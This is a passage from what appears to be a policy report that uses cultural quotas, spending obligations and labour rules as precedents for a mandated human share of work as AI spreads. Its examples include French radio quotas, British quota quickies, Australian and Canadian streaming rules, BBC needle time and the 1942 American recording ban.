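| Whole day | 16 | | 640,000 | 40% | 160,000 |

The station meets the quota exactly, but its exposure share is only 25% (160,000 of 640,000 listener-hours). A station that played 40% protected music at all hours would have an exposure share of 40%, yet the regulator would record the same airtime for both. A streaming service that had to offer a minimum share of songs written by people could get round the quota even more easily, by keeping the required number in its catalogue and recommending other songs.

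French radio stations do shift protected music in this way, though on a much smaller scale. Kyle and Niu studied 11.5 million plays between January 2013 and April 2016 on 34 national stations, which together had more than 90% of the market. They used the same logs that the French regulator uses to check compliance. Most stations had to devote either 35% or 40% of their music to songs in French. The quota applied from 6.30 a.m. to 10.30 p.m. on weekdays and from 8 a.m. at weekends, so stations could not fill it in the middle of the night.

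Measuring the shift is difficult because the music also affects audience size. If few people are listening while a station plays French songs, the station may have chosen a quiet hour, or the songs may have driven listeners away. Kyle and Niu dealt with this by predicting each station's audience from the hour, day and month, which affect how many people listen for reasons unrelated to the playlist, such as commuting and school holidays.

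The quota led stations to play about 1.5 more minutes of French music every 15 minutes when it applied, compared with an average of 3.1 minutes. Fun Radio, a station for young listeners, played very little French music outside quota hours.

Stations also cut French music as their audience grew. When the audience multiplied by about 2.7 (one unit on the study's logarithmic scale), French music fell by about 10% and English-language music by 3%. The cuts were closer in airtime, at about 17 seconds per quarter of an hour for French music and 12 for English, because stations already played more than twice as much English music. Much of the reduction in both made room for advertising and talk, which stations expand when more people are listening.

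The effect on exposure is therefore small on average. If the same pattern held for a fivefold rise in audience, as in the example above, French songs would fall from about 31% of French and English airtime to about 29%. Some of that drop may have little to do with avoiding the quota. Commuters at 8 a.m. and teenagers at 8 p.m. like different music, so a station may change its playlist partly to suit its listeners' tastes.

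Averages also hide a difference between private and public stations. Kyle and Niu calculated how many people French music would have reached if every station had played exactly its quota in every quarter of an hour. It actually reached considerably fewer people than this on private stations, and more on public stations, which depend less on advertising. But most stations also fell short of their quotas overall, so part of the private stations' audience shortfall is due to non-compliance rather than timing.

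French stations also had to play a minimum share of new music, which most of them exceeded anyway. Kyle and Niu found no sign that stations saved their new music for hours with few listeners. Stations seem to move protected work to those hours only when a quota requires more of it than they want to play.

### Britain's quota quickies

American film distributors in 1930s Britain met their quota with cheaply made British films. The Cinematograph Films Act 1927 measured the quota in feet of film and set no minimum for cost or quality. Once the quota reached 20% in 1936, each foot of British film allowed a company to bring in four feet of foreign film.

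Many distributors commissioned British films as cheaply as they could, and the trade called the results "quota quickies". BFI's *10 great quota quickies* gives the budget as £1 a foot, or about £6,000 for a film lasting just over an hour. *Financial and Political Aspects of State Intervention in the British Film Industry* (Street, 1985) cites an estimate by the film-trade statistician Simon Rowson that American companies spent £50,000 to £100,000 on a Hollywood production but often only £3,000 to £4,000 on a British quota film. At a 20% quota, a £4,000 quickie added about £1,000 to the cost of importing each of four Hollywood films of the same length. Spending more on the British film would not have allowed the distributor to import more films.

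The distributors' returns make it fairly clear which of them wanted British films. Street gives these figures for 1934–35, in thousands of feet:

| Distributor | British film required | British film registered |
|---|---|---|
| Universal (American) | 113 | 113 |
| Paramount (American) | 97 | 98 |
| MGM (American) | 89 | 89 |
| Radio Pictures (American) | 78 | 78 |
| Fox (American) | 69 | 69 |
| United Artists (American) | 27 | 52 |
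| Gaumont-British | 47 | 210 |
| Wardour (British) | 31 | 120 |

Eight of the nine American companies that Street lists finished within a thousand feet (about eleven minutes of film) of the minimum. They were paying to meet the quota, as Nine did with its children's drama in Australia. Gaumont-British, which also made films and owned cinemas, registered more than four times its minimum.

Quality followed the same pattern. The cinema owners' association gave each film a mark, and in the year to June 1934, 74% of the British films from the main British distributors scored eight or more, compared with 9% of those from American distributors. United Artists was again the exception, with all of its British films scoring at least eight. It wanted good films to sell in both countries and had contracts with two of the better British producers. Cinema owners wanted a lower quota, which gave them a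 reason to mark British films harshly, but they had that reason whether the distributor was British or American.

American distributors had a partial excuse. Sam Eckman of MGM told the Departmental Committee on Cinematograph Films (the Moyne Committee) that the best British producers would not distribute through MGM. Several of those producers belonged to groups that had their own distributors and cinemas. A shortage of good films for sale might explain why MGM bought mediocre ones, but not why companies with the budgets of Hollywood studios spent £4,000 on a film.

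Measuring films by length also gave companies a reason to leave bad scenes in. The director Adrian Brunel recalled that the contract for the quickie *The Prison Breaker* prevented the editor from making cuts that Brunel thought would have turned a terrible picture into an acceptable one.

#### Did anyone watch them?

Some cinemas allegedly met their own quota by screening British films to almost nobody. *Quota and Quality* (1936), published in the film technicians' union journal *The Cine Technician*, summarises the union's evidence that some of these films ran only "in the morning dust of the theatre". An official told the Departmental Committee on Cinematograph Films that the cinemas' quota multiplied the length of each film by the number of times it was shown during opening hours. A nearly empty morning screening therefore counted as much as a full one on Saturday night.

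It is hard to say how common these screenings were, because the union was quoting other people's accounts. When the Departmental Committee on Cinematograph Films questioned its representatives about a passage on charwomen, they confirmed that they had not written it. Cinemas as a whole did not need such screenings to meet the quota. In the year to September 1935, they were required to give 15% of their screenings to British films and gave 25.5%.

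The number of days for which cinemas booked each film is better evidence. Street reports these figures for 1933–34:

| Days booked | British films | Foreign films |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 32% | 21% |
| 3,000 to 5,000 | 44% | 70% |
| Over 5,000 | 24% | 9% |

(The official categories leave a gap between 2,000 and 3,000 days.)

British films were more likely than foreign ones to do badly, but also much more likely to do very well, as we would expect if some producers were making films for audiences and others were making them for the quota. Popular British films kept the average up, so a cinema chain with a good supply of them could easily exceed its quota. Independent cinemas had more trouble because the big chains kept many of the best films and could refuse bad ones more easily, since they placed larger orders. The quickies therefore went disproportionately to the cinemas with the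 least choice.

Rowson thought that the quickies also harmed better British films. Cinemas would show a quickie on the same programme as an expensive Hollywood feature, so audiences kept comparing the worst British films with the best American ones and could easily conclude that British films were inferior. Street finds that some cheap comedies were popular, especially in the north of England, and that British films as a whole gained popularity during the 1930s. Any damage the quickies did to the reputation of British films was therefore not enough to reverse that trend.

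#### The case for the quickies

The quickies also gave people work and practice. Michael Powell, who later co-directed *The Red Shoes*, made 23 films in the early 1930s, many of them quickies. David Lean, who later directed *Lawrence of Arabia*, edited several, including *The Ghost Camera* (1933). The BFI praises that film's adventurous camerawork and Lean's editing, though one of its stars, John Mills, remembered joining in the audience's jeers so that nobody would recognise him. Chibnall's *Quota Quickies* (2007) also lists Laurence Olivier and Vivien Leigh among the people who started out in these films.

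In 1931, the seven main American distributors acquired 44 British films for their quotas from 36 different producers. Brunel thought that for most British film-makers the choice was "this or nothing", and that steady work on simple productions made many of them experts.

The technicians' union disagreed, telling the Moyne Committee that quickies meant low pay, long hours and poor equipment, and that ambitious productions, which tended to hire foreign specialists, were a better place to learn. Both accounts may be right. Lean and Powell are a selective sample, since people remember the quickie-makers who became famous, and some of those would surely have found another way in. Still, directors and editors need practice, and without the quota there would have been far fewer films to work on. The quickies did part of what supporters of a mandated human share would want, because they kept people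 working and earning in a trade that cheaper imports might have closed to them.

Some historians also defend the films themselves. Napper, in *British Cinema and Middlebrow Culture in the Interwar Years*, argues that British filmmakers of the period deliberately made films unlike Hollywood's to appeal to the growing lower middle class, and that critics have mistaken this difference for weakness. His argument covers British films in general, so it is a better defence of the quota than of the cheapest films made under it.

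### Repeating the same songs

By 2015, French politicians were complaining that radio stations met the language quota by repeating the same few French songs. Perona thinks the quota caused this. He cites Heritiana Ranaivoson's finding that the average song on French radio was played 3.3 times a week in 1997 and 6.6 times a week in 2005. The French-language share of airtime grew by much less, so Perona infers that the number of different French songs fell.

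This is weak evidence that the quota was responsible. Perona dates the start of the quota to 1996, so both figures come from after it began. The figures also cover songs in every language, and stations may have been repeating hits more often for other reasons. Arcom's *Listen to streaming music*, a study by the French media regulator, found that songs stay in the top radio charts for about 12 weeks, compared with about three on streaming services. Radio stations seem to repeat songs out of habit, and a quota may just extend that habit to French songs.

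Perona also gives the quota as 60%. The general requirement was 40%, while 60% applied to stations specialising in older French music, under an option that parliament created in 2000 (Assemblée nationale).

Parliament responded to the complaints with a law in July 2016 aimed at repetition. Once a station's ten most-played French songs make up more than half of its French-language plays, further plays of those songs no longer count towards the quota. The Local's *Trouble as France runs out of French music* (2015) reported a 24-hour protest against the change by independent stations and large networks such as NRJ before it passed. Stations also won a concession in March 2016, when some had their quotas cut from 40% to 35%. Because both changes came in the same year, it would be difficult to separate their effects.

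The stations' commercial argument was that quotas drive listeners to streaming services, which have no quotas. Radio has been losing listeners, but Frenchly's *Should France still have French language song quotas for radio stations* describes one autumn survey in which the losers included NRJ and Skyrock, which have low quotas, Nostalgie, which has a high one, and the public classical station France Musique. If quotas were the main cause, stations with low quotas should have done better. Arcom found that rap dominates the most popular songs on streaming services, and that people in France now mainly listen to rap in French. Young listeners evidently like plenty of French music. Stations that struggle to fill their quotas may be short of French songs in the styles they prefer to play.

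### Filling the schedule

Canada had a similar problem with daytime television. Private stations had to fill 55% of the broadcast day with Canadian programmes, and news, talk shows and repeats all counted. In March 2015 the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, dropped the daytime quota for local stations and kept a quota of 50% between 6 p.m. and 11 p.m. It argued that the old rule rewarded quantity and that broadcasters were meeting it by repeating the same programmes.

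Dropping most of a quota need not reduce the audience it guarantees. In the radio example, a rule that required 50% protected music in the four peak hours and none at other times would reserve only 12.5% of the day's airtime. But it would guarantee an exposure share of 31%, more than the 25% the station delivered under the 40% rule. It would also leave fewer hours to fill with repeats.

Another way to prevent filler is to exclude cheap kinds of work, as Britain did in 1927. Newsreels, nature films and films about industry could not normally count towards the film quota, because distributors would have bought them instead of studio films with actors and crews. But the exclusion also covered most documentaries, when John Grierson and others were turning British documentary into a serious art. Street blames it for the decline of British short films, from 170,000 feet in 1929 to 68,000 in 1935.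 Foreign shorts fell by only about 3% over the same years, so something must have affected British shorts in particular. The exclusion may not have been the only cause, since the law also let distributors replace missing short films with extra feet of long ones.

### Changing what counts as domestic

The 1927 Act defined a British film as one made anywhere in the British Empire, so a distributor could also save money by using films made elsewhere in the Empire. Universal got many of its cheap quota films from Australia. When New South Wales planned its own film quota in 1934, British producers feared that American companies would make quickies in Australia that counted towards both quotas. Street finds that the results were less disastrous than the producers had expected.

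In 1998 Australia's High Court ruled in favour of Project Blue Sky, a group of New Zealand producers who objected to Australia's television quota. A trade agreement required Australia to treat New Zealand's services as favourably as its own, and Australian law required the broadcasting regulator to follow such agreements. The regulator then rewrote the rule so that New Zealand programmes counted as Australian. An Australian network could then meet part of its quota with programmes that had already earned back their costs in New Zealand, without hiring anyone in Australia.

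This happened without any company breaking or bending the rule. A country that mandated a human share using a strict definition of human work could end up in the same position if a trade agreement required it to accept a partner's looser definition.

### Would stricter enforcement have helped?

Weak enforcement caused some of these failures. Most French stations fell short of their language quotas, but the regulator recorded only seven to ten violations a year and imposed mild penalties. Heavier fines would probably have put more French music on air.

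Britain had trouble enforcing its ban on blind booking, in which a distributor makes a cinema hire films before anyone has seen them. This mattered for quality because distributors could use such deals to make cinemas take quickies along with the Hollywood films the cinemas wanted. An official told the Departmental Committee on Cinematograph Films that the ban was "largely ineffective and unenforceable". Only the parties to an illegal deal could prove it existed, and cinema owners feared that distributors would cut off their films if they gave evidence.

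But most of the methods were legal, so enforcing the same rules more strictly would not have stopped them.

| Method | Example | Legal? | A rule that would target it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using quiet hours | French radio | Yes | Count listeners, or set a quota for peak hours |
| Cheap production | Quota quickies | Yes | Test each film's cost or quality |
| Near-empty screenings | British cinemas | Yes, during opening hours | Count tickets sold |
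| Repetition | French radio | Yes | Limit how many plays of a song count |
| Filler | Canadian daytime television | Yes | Exclude repeats and cheap genres |
| Wider definitions | Empire films, New Zealand programmes | Yes | Narrow the definition, if treaties allow |
| Missing the quota | French radio | No | Raise the penalties |

The quickies are the clearest case. American distributors met their legal minimum almost to the foot, and inspecting every reel would have revealed no violation. The government did not collect the information that would have revealed the problem. When an MP asked in 1935 what British films cost to make, the trade minister replied that he had no information on the cost per foot (Hansard).

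The quota also did not make quickies inevitable. United Artists distributed good British films under the same law because it had a use for them. MGM was responsible for some of the worst quickies, but Murphy (1988), in *The British Film Industry*, notes that it went on to make well-regarded films such as *Goodbye, Mr Chips* after a new Act in 1938 favoured fewer, more expensive productions. A quota that counts only quantity gives a reluctant company no reason to care about quality, and most of the American distributors bought quickies under this one.

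The Moyne Committee recommended that an independent commission watch each film and decide whether it had enough entertainment value and general merit to count towards the quota. The commission's members could have no financial ties to the film trade. The trade objected to outside interference and argued that viewing every film would be impractical. The government rejected the proposal.

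## Do spending rules, minimum budgets and subsidies work better than quotas?

The British government would not let a commission judge films on merit, so it used cost as a rough substitute. The Cinematograph Films Act 1938 kept the quota but set a minimum budget for films that could count towards it. Governments elsewhere have since tried counting some programmes for more points than others, setting how much companies must spend, and paying producers directly. These measures make it harder to meet the requirements with worthless work, but companies have found other ways to economise.

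### Britain sets a minimum budget

Under the 1938 Act, a long British film counted only if its makers spent at least £7,500 on labour, and at least £1 a foot. Labour was about half of a typical budget, so the cheapest film that counted now cost around £15,000, compared with £6,000 for a quickie. A film counted twice towards a distributor's quota if its labour cost £3 a foot, and three times if it cost £5 a foot.

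Suppose a distributor needed 45,000 feet of British film and each of its films was 7,500 feet long, or about 83 minutes.

| Labour cost per foot | Credit | Films needed | Total labour bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | Single | 6 | £45,000 |
| £3 | Double | 3 | £67,500 |
| £5 | Triple | 2 | £75,000 |

A distributor that wanted to comply at the lowest cost would still have ordered six cheap films. The triple credit appealed to companies that expected to earn back the extra £30,000, such as MGM, which could show *Goodbye, Mr Chips* in America as well as Britain.

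Total output fell steeply, from almost 230 long British films registered in the year to March 1938 to about 100 in the following year. The minimum budget was bound to hurt small producers, who had depended on orders for quickies and could seldom raise more than twice the money for each film. But output also fell because film finance had collapsed in 1937, after investors lost heavily on ambitious productions, and because the Act cut the distributors' quota from 20% to 15%. War broke out in 1939, so we cannot know where output would have settled.

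In the example, making two films instead of six raises the labour bill by two thirds. That is good for workers' total income but probably bad for beginners, because expensive films spend more on stars and can take fewer risks with an unknown editor. The new rule priced out the quickies on which David Lean and Michael Powell learned their trade.

Basing the minimum on labour cost rather than total cost would matter more today, because a studio could not meet it by buying computing power. But a studio could meet it by paying one famous actor £7,500, and inflation reduces the real value of any minimum set by law in pounds.

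### Points for genre and budget

Australia has a more finely graded version of the same idea. Since 2021, each commercial network has had to earn 250 points a year from new Australian programmes, with more points per hour for programmes that cost more to make. Networks choose their mix of drama, children's programmes and documentaries, although the rules cap the points from documentaries.

This removes much of the incentive to fill a quota with the cheapest possible hours. But the networks used their new freedom to drop children's drama. When a single total replaces separate minimums, a company can drop whichever kind of programme it values least. To prevent this, a regulator has to set the points for each genre high enough to make up for its cost and small audience, and adjust them as both change.

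### Fixing the money instead of the hours

A company can meet a spending obligation with one expensive series or ten cheap ones at the same total cost, so it has some reason to make programmes that people will watch. How much protection the obligation gives depends on what the spending is a share of.

Australian pay-television companies must spend 10% of their drama budgets on new Australian drama. According to the Australian Government's *Australian screen content requirements for subscription video on demand services* (2025), those budgets came to A$106 million in 2023–24, so the rule guaranteed only about A$10 million of Australian drama, well below earlier years. The guaranteed amount fell because the companies' budgets shrank as viewers moved to streaming services, which had no such duty, and not because the companies evaded the rule.

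Australia extended the duty to streaming in December 2025. The Parliament of Australia's *Communications Legislation Amendment* Act (2025) covers subscription services with at least one million paying Australian subscribers. According to the Office for the Arts' summary, they must spend at least 10% of their programme budget for Australia, or 7.5% of their Australian revenue, on new local drama, children's, documentary, arts and educational programmes. A service that spends too little can carry the shortfall forward for two years before it risks a penalty, and must still make it up after that.

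The companies choose between the two calculations. A service with A$800 million in Australian revenue that spends A$400 million on programmes for Australia would owe A$40 million under the calculation based on programme spending and A$60 million under the one based on revenue. It would choose the first, as would any service whose programme spending is below 75% of its revenue. If AI then cut the cost of its programmes by three quarters while subscribers kept paying the same, the duty based on programme spending would fall to A$10 million. The duty based on revenue would stay at A$60 million, but the company wouldn't have to choose it.

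Programme spending is also hard to verify for a global company. The total includes shows commissioned for the whole world, so someone must decide how much of the cost of an American series belongs to Australia. Revenue is simpler, though ACMA's *Australian content requirement for subscription video on demand services* notes that the Act does not define it, and companies could dispute how much to count from a subscription that bundles video with other services. Parliament anticipated some of these problems by letting ACMA rule on whether particular sums count. ACMA can also declare that a programme was never eligible, a power of case-by-case judgement similar to the one the British government refused to create in the 1930s.

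Two older weaknesses remain. New Zealand programmes still count as Australian, and children's programmes have no separate minimum. The law also leaves out services that carry mainly user-made videos, such as YouTube, and many children have switched to these.

The first compliance reports are due in February 2027, so there are no results yet. Even then, it may be hard to tell what the law achieved. The large streaming services already spent an average of A$333.5 million a year on Australian programmes between 2021 and 2024, and Mediaweek reported a 40% rise in investment before the law applied. Some companies may have been preparing for the law, or they may have wanted more Australian programmes anyway. If they were already above 10%, the law will change little until they want to cut back.

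### Canada's rules of May 2026

Canada went further and based its main obligation on revenue. The CRTC's *The Path Forward* (2026), published on 21 May, would require Canadian broadcasting groups with at least C$25 million in annual revenue to spend 25% of it on Canadian programmes. The three largest groups, Bell, Rogers and Quebecor, previously owed 30% to 45%. Streaming services that meet the same revenue threshold and do not belong to Canadian broadcasters would owe 15%, including a 5% contribution, mostly to production funds, that the CRTC introduced in 2024.

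These rates were a compromise. Several groups had proposed 30% for everyone, while Netflix, Apple and Roku wanted no more than 5% for streaming services, and Rogers wanted 5% for everyone. The CRTC expected the system to deliver over C$2 billion for Canadian programming.

Since a company could meet a simple spending rule by buying existing programmes or paying for dubbing, the CRTC also restricted how the largest companies could spend the money. A streaming service with C$1 billion in Canadian revenue would owe C$150 million. At least C$45 million of that would have to go to French-language programmes, half of it to new ones made with Canadian partners who hold most of the copyright. Large broadcasters would have to put 15% of their obligation into news. These conditions make the rule harder to satisfy with filler, but the regulator has to audit each one.

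Spending rules, minimum budgets and subsidies don't guarantee that anyone sees the programmes. In a companion decision issued the same day, also titled *The Path Forward* (2026), the CRTC said that Canadian work should be visible even to people who are not looking for it, but declined to set targets because there is no widely accepted way to measure visibility across services. A spending obligation can therefore fund a series that a recommendation system never shows to anyone, much as the British quota led to films that played in empty cinemas in the morning.

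#### The government reverses course

The spending rules never took effect. On 3 June, before the CRTC had written them into conditions for each company, the Government of Canada (2026) told it to review them. The government instead offered the industry C$600 million a year of public money, arguing that the companies would pass the cost of the rules on to subscribers. *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers' financial contributions* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that the Motion Picture Association and the US ambassador had pressed for a change while Canada was seeking to renew its trade pact with the United States.

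In July, the government told the Federal Court of Appeal in a letter that it wanted to eliminate the 5% contribution too, according to Global News' *Ottawa seeks to ‘eliminate’ streamers’ Cancon base contributions*. Trade talks then broke down, partly over visibility rules, which the CRTC said it would continue to develop (Karadeglija's *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes* (2026)). The government still planned to drop the payments after the talks collapsed, according to Legree's *‘Nothing further to report’* (2026). This is some evidence that trade was not the only reason for the plan, though the government may have hoped to resume negotiations.

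The public money looks generous for now. Geist (2026) calculates in *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy* that the Canada Media Fund will receive C$213.4 million, compared with about C$56 million from streaming services under the 2024 contribution, and that the Indigenous Screen Office will get C$51 million instead of an estimated C$14 million. Geist calls this a windfall at more than double the cost. The comparison is a little unfair, because the May decision would have tripled what streaming services owed, and the government said it was replacing that support as well. But the companies would have spent much of the extra money on Canadian programmes of their own choice, so Geist is right that the funds are getting far more than they would have otherwise.

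It is also much less secure. The June announcement promised C$600 million a year, but The Canadian Press' *Federal government won’t clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (2026) reported on 13 November that the budget provided the money only for the current fiscal year. The culture minister, Marc Miller, insisted that streaming companies would eventually have to pay but gave no date (Van Dyk's *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay* (2026)). The prime minister had said that a tax on big technology companies wasn't necessary. Policy Options' *Weighing Ottawa’s $600-million alternative to the Netflix tax* (2026) warns that public funding may leave Canadian content vulnerable to decisions in Ottawa.

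Canada therefore has no evidence on whether a 15% obligation increases production. Its experience does show that such an obligation can be vulnerable when it falls on a few large foreign companies whose government is willing to oppose it on their behalf. An obligation on AI companies to pay for human work could meet the same opposition.

### European shares and French subsidies

The European Union's audiovisual directive, as amended in 2018, requires on-demand services to ensure that European works make up at least 30% of their catalogues and to give those works prominence. Member states can also require services to invest in production or pay a levy, including services based in another member state that target viewers in their country. They can exempt services with small audiences or low turnover.

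The catalogue share is the weaker of the two instruments. It counts titles, so an old film that costs almost nothing to license counts as much as a new one. A service with 4,000 titles, 800 of them European, can reach 30% by adding 572 cheap European films or by removing 1,334 non-European titles, which earns European producers nothing. British programmes still count as European after Brexit because the definition follows a European treaty that extends beyond the EU.

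A spending rule based on national revenue avoids both problems. France requires large subscription services to spend at least 20% of their French revenue on European and French-language works, or more if they want to show films soon after their cinema release.

France also taxes every cinema ticket, including tickets for Hollywood films, and uses the money to support production. Part of this support is automatic credit, which a producer earns in proportion to a film's ticket sales and must invest in another film. Unlike the other instruments here, this one rewards producers for attracting audiences. It also depends less on each year's budget because a dedicated tax funds it.

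French films have accounted for between 35% and 45% of cinema tickets sold in France in most recent years, which is high for Europe. Subsidies may not be the main reason, since Korean films had a larger share in Korea for years with far smaller subsidies. Selective grants, which a committee awards on merit, may support films that few people want to see. Supporting such films can be a reasonable aim for cultural policy, but it does little to raise the exposure share.

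### New Zealand's voluntary target

New Zealand gave up much of its freedom to impose broadcasting quotas when it made trade commitments in the 1990s. In 2002, commercial radio stations instead agreed with the government to raise the share of New Zealand music they played to 20% by 2006. The share had been around 2% in the mid-1990s, and the stations reached the target about a year early.

This is probably the best result of any instrument here relative to the enforcement involved, but the target caused only part of the increase. Much of the increase came before the agreement, while a public agency, NZ On Air, was paying for recordings and videos and promoting them to stations. The stations also knew that the government had been considering a compulsory quota. Ferreira and Waldfogel counted New Zealand among their four quota countries, so their estimate partly reflects subsidy, persuasion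 and the threat of a quota. The share fell back below 20% in some later years, and nobody could fine the stations.

### Canadian radio and its rivals

A rule that binds only some companies may help the others take their customers. Canadian radio stations made this argument in 2025, when the CRTC reviewed its music rules. Most commercial stations must devote 35% of their popular music to Canadian songs, and French-language stations must devote 65% of their vocal music to songs in French. The Canadian Association of Broadcasters (2025) asked the CRTC to cut these quotas to 25% and 40%.

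The Association argued that stations were losing listeners to streaming services without music quotas, and that profitability had fallen to a record low of 3%. It put the "natural" level of demand for Canadian music at about 10%. Canadian artists averaged 8.1% of streams in Canada between January and August 2025, and had 10.2% of streams of the 10,000 most popular songs in 2023. Stations therefore had to play songs their listeners did not want, or overplay the few Canadian songs those listeners liked.

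Music groups replied that radio was still important to Canadian musicians and that weaker quotas would reduce support for them. The Association's own figures support their case. If Canadian music makes up 8% to 10% of listening on streaming services, where no quota applies, and 35% on radio, where one does, then Canadian musicians would clearly lose a great deal of airplay without the quota. The streaming figure also partly reflects what the services recommend, so it doesn't simply measure demand.

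The Association's evidence that quotas are driving listeners away is weaker. American commercial radio has no domestic quota, yet it has also lost listeners and advertising, and iHeartMedia, Cumulus and Audacy have all been through bankruptcy. Lower quotas might slow the decline of Canadian stations, but they would have to slow it a lot for Canadian musicians to benefit. Suppose radio's share of music listening falls to 25% under the present quota, streaming services make up the rest, and 8% of listening on those services is to Canadian music. Canadian songs would then get about 15% of all listening. With a 25% quota, radio would have to keep 40% of all listening for Canadian songs to get the same share.

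The stations still have a reasonable complaint about unequal treatment. Streaming services owed a 5% financial contribution at the time, but they did not have to play or recommend any Canadian songs. The Canadian Association of Broadcasters wanted the services to make measurable commitments to visibility, but the CRTC does not yet know how to measure visibility.

Some of the Association's other proposals would have weakened the quota without changing the percentage. One would have counted a song as Canadian if at least one of its performers or writers was Canadian, which could have brought in many international hits. Another would have counted each play of an Indigenous or emerging artist twice, which has the same drawback as the 1938 film multiplier. A station could have met a 25% quota with 12.5% Canadian music if every Canadian song it played earned double credit.

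### How the instruments compare

The costs of checking in this table are rough judgements, based on the records a regulator would need.

| Instrument | What it counts | Cost of checking | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airtime or catalogue quota | Hours, plays or titles | Low, from logs and catalogues | Cheap or unseen work |
| Minimum budget | Cost of each production | Moderate, since someone must audit each one | Fewer productions, and small producers drop out |
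| Points | Hours weighted by genre and cost | Moderate | Companies abandon genres that earn too few points |
| Share of programme spending | Protected spending out of all programme spending | High for global companies | The duty shrinks when programmes get cheaper |
| Share of revenue | Protected spending out of sales | Moderate, but bundles are difficult | Money goes to the easiest eligible work, and foreign companies lobby for repeal |
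| Subsidy | Grants or ticket sales | Moderate | Budget cuts, or work with little audience |
| Voluntary target | Plays | Low | No penalty for missing it |

Requiring companies to spend a share of revenue on human work is the most promising model for a mandated human share, because it is the only obligation in the table that keeps its value as machines get cheaper. It would protect human income better than human presence, since a company could spend the whole amount on a few stars. Adding a minimum number of people or productions would help, but it would require more auditing. A government could also tax AI and subsidise human work directly. This would give it more control over who gets the money, but human workers would depend on the next budget as much as Canadian producers do now.

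## Have rules requiring human labour held back machines before?

Content quotas and spending rules mostly protect one country's producers from another's. A few older rules protected workers from machines, which makes them closer precedents for a mandated human share. British musicians limited how many records the radio could play. American musicians made radio stations hire players they did not want, and American railways kept firemen on diesel locomotives, which had no fire to tend. India reserved certain textiles for hand weavers. None of these rules stopped the machines from spreading, but some kept people in work for decades.

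### Needle time on British radio

From the 1930s until the late 1980s, British broadcasters could play only a fixed number of hours of records each week, an allowance the trade called "needle time". *Negotiating needletime* (Cloonan, 2016) traces its history through the BBC's archives.

The limit rested on copyright. In 1933 a court ruled that a Bristol café needed a record company's permission to play its records in public. The record companies then formed Phonographic Performance Limited (PPL) to license such uses, and PPL sold the BBC a set number of hours. At first the companies had their own reason to want a limit. They feared that people would not buy a record they could hear free on the radio. Many in the industry later decided that airplay sold records, and record companies employed people to persuade the BBC to play theirs while PPL was still rationing the hours.

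The limit survived largely because of the Musicians' Union, which was not a party to the agreements. The union wanted live players to fill the airtime, and it had leverage because both sides needed its members. The BBC was the country's biggest employer of musicians, and the record companies needed session players. In 1946 PPL promised the union that it would cut the BBC's hours, and agreed to pay the union 12.5% of PPL's net income on behalf of the unnamed players on records. The union spent this money on live music, and PPL barred it from using the money to finance strikes against PPL's members.

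The allowance for the BBC's national radio stations fell to 22 hours a week by the early 1950s and then rose steeply.

| Agreement | Hours of records a week, national radio | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 22 | £70,000 |
| 1964 | 75 | £335,500 |
| 1968 | 82 | £400,062 |
| 1978 | 127 | £1.1 million |
| 1984–85 | 162 | £5 million |

(The fees also covered regional, overseas and television services.)

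The union got something in return for most of these increases. In 1964 it dropped its objection to 47 extra hours, and the BBC agreed to set up a training orchestra for about 65 young players, which ran from 1966 to 1977. Deals in 1978 and 1981 committed the BBC to spending set amounts on live musicians. When commercial radio began in 1973, stations could fill half their airtime with records but had to spend at least 3% of their advertising revenue on live music. By then needle time was more a way for the union to bargain for jobs than a barrier to recorded music.

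It is hard to say how many jobs the needle-time limit saved. The union had 28,960 members in 1954 and 37,637 in 1984, but membership is a poor measure of work, and the pop boom created plenty of work in pubs and clubs that was unrelated to needle time. Former union officials told Cloonan that the limit raised musicians' earnings and that relaxing it destroyed employment, but they are hardly neutral. Cloonan also notes that nobody had done much research on whether records on the radio put musicians out of work.

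The best evidence comes from 1980, when the BBC planned to close five of its eleven orchestras and its musicians went on strike. The BBC could have played more records to replace the missing music, but PPL, which licensed records for broadcast, refused to allow any extra hours. The BBC ended up keeping three of the five orchestras. The limit on records may not have decided the outcome, but it did prevent the BBC from replacing the strikers with recordings.

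Broadcasters also found ways to fill airtime without hiring the musicians listeners wanted to hear. When the BBC launched its pop station, Radio 1, in 1967, it was allowed too few hours of records to play hits all day, so its house orchestras played cover versions and its disc jockeys talked. Pirate stations had already shown that listeners preferred hits. They broadcast pop around the clock from ships outside the licensing system from 1964 until Parliament made it illegal to supply them in 1967. The limit on records had one good side effect, which was that the BBC invited artists to record exclusive sessions, including the Beatles and the many who played for the disc jockey John Peel.

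The musicians the union most wanted to protect were mainly orchestral players, but the public wanted pop records, so the limit became increasingly hard to defend. In 1988 the Monopolies and Mergers Commission concluded that the limit was anti-competitive. According to Hansard (1988), the government accepted this on the day it published the report and agreed that PPL should also stop requiring larger discotheques to employ musicians. Commercial stations and PPL had already agreed to lift the limit for a trial period. In 1989 ministers decided to implement the recommendations with only minor changes (Hansard (1989)).

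The limit on playing records ended after about fifty years, but broadcasters still had to pay to play them.

### The American recording ban

The American Federation of Musicians took a more drastic step on 1 August 1942, when its president, James Petrillo, stopped its members from making any records. The union had roughly 136,000 members, according to Defrancesco (2022), and the ban lasted 27 months.

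*The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953) describes how the record companies coped with the ban. They had stockpiled recordings beforehand, and they also reissued old ones. They recorded singers with choirs instead of bands until Petrillo warned the singers to stop. They also tried harmonicas and ocarinas, which union rules did not cover. A few musicians made illicit records under names such as Peter Piper, and other records came from Mexico and Cuba. A wartime shortage of shellac also made it easier for the companies to wait, since it limited how many records they could press.

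The government failed to end the ban. A wartime labour board ordered the musicians back to work, and President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to comply, but he refused. The companies gave in because they were competing with one another. Decca signed with the union in September 1943 and was soon recording almost all the new songs. Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944, when shellac was easier to get and they risked losing their artists to Decca.

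Under the settlement, companies could make as many records as they liked and radio stations could keep playing them. The companies paid the union a levy on each record, from a quarter of a cent on the cheapest discs to five cents on a two-dollar one. About 600 companies eventually accepted these terms. Leiter points out that the union had given up one of its main aims, keeping records off the radio.

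The levy raised more than $4.5 million by the end of 1947. The union used the money to pay musicians for nearly 19,000 free performances at schools, veterans' hospitals and other places. In the first round, most local branches received only $10.43 per member, enough to pay a musician for about 45 minutes at the union's 1946 rate for recording sessions.

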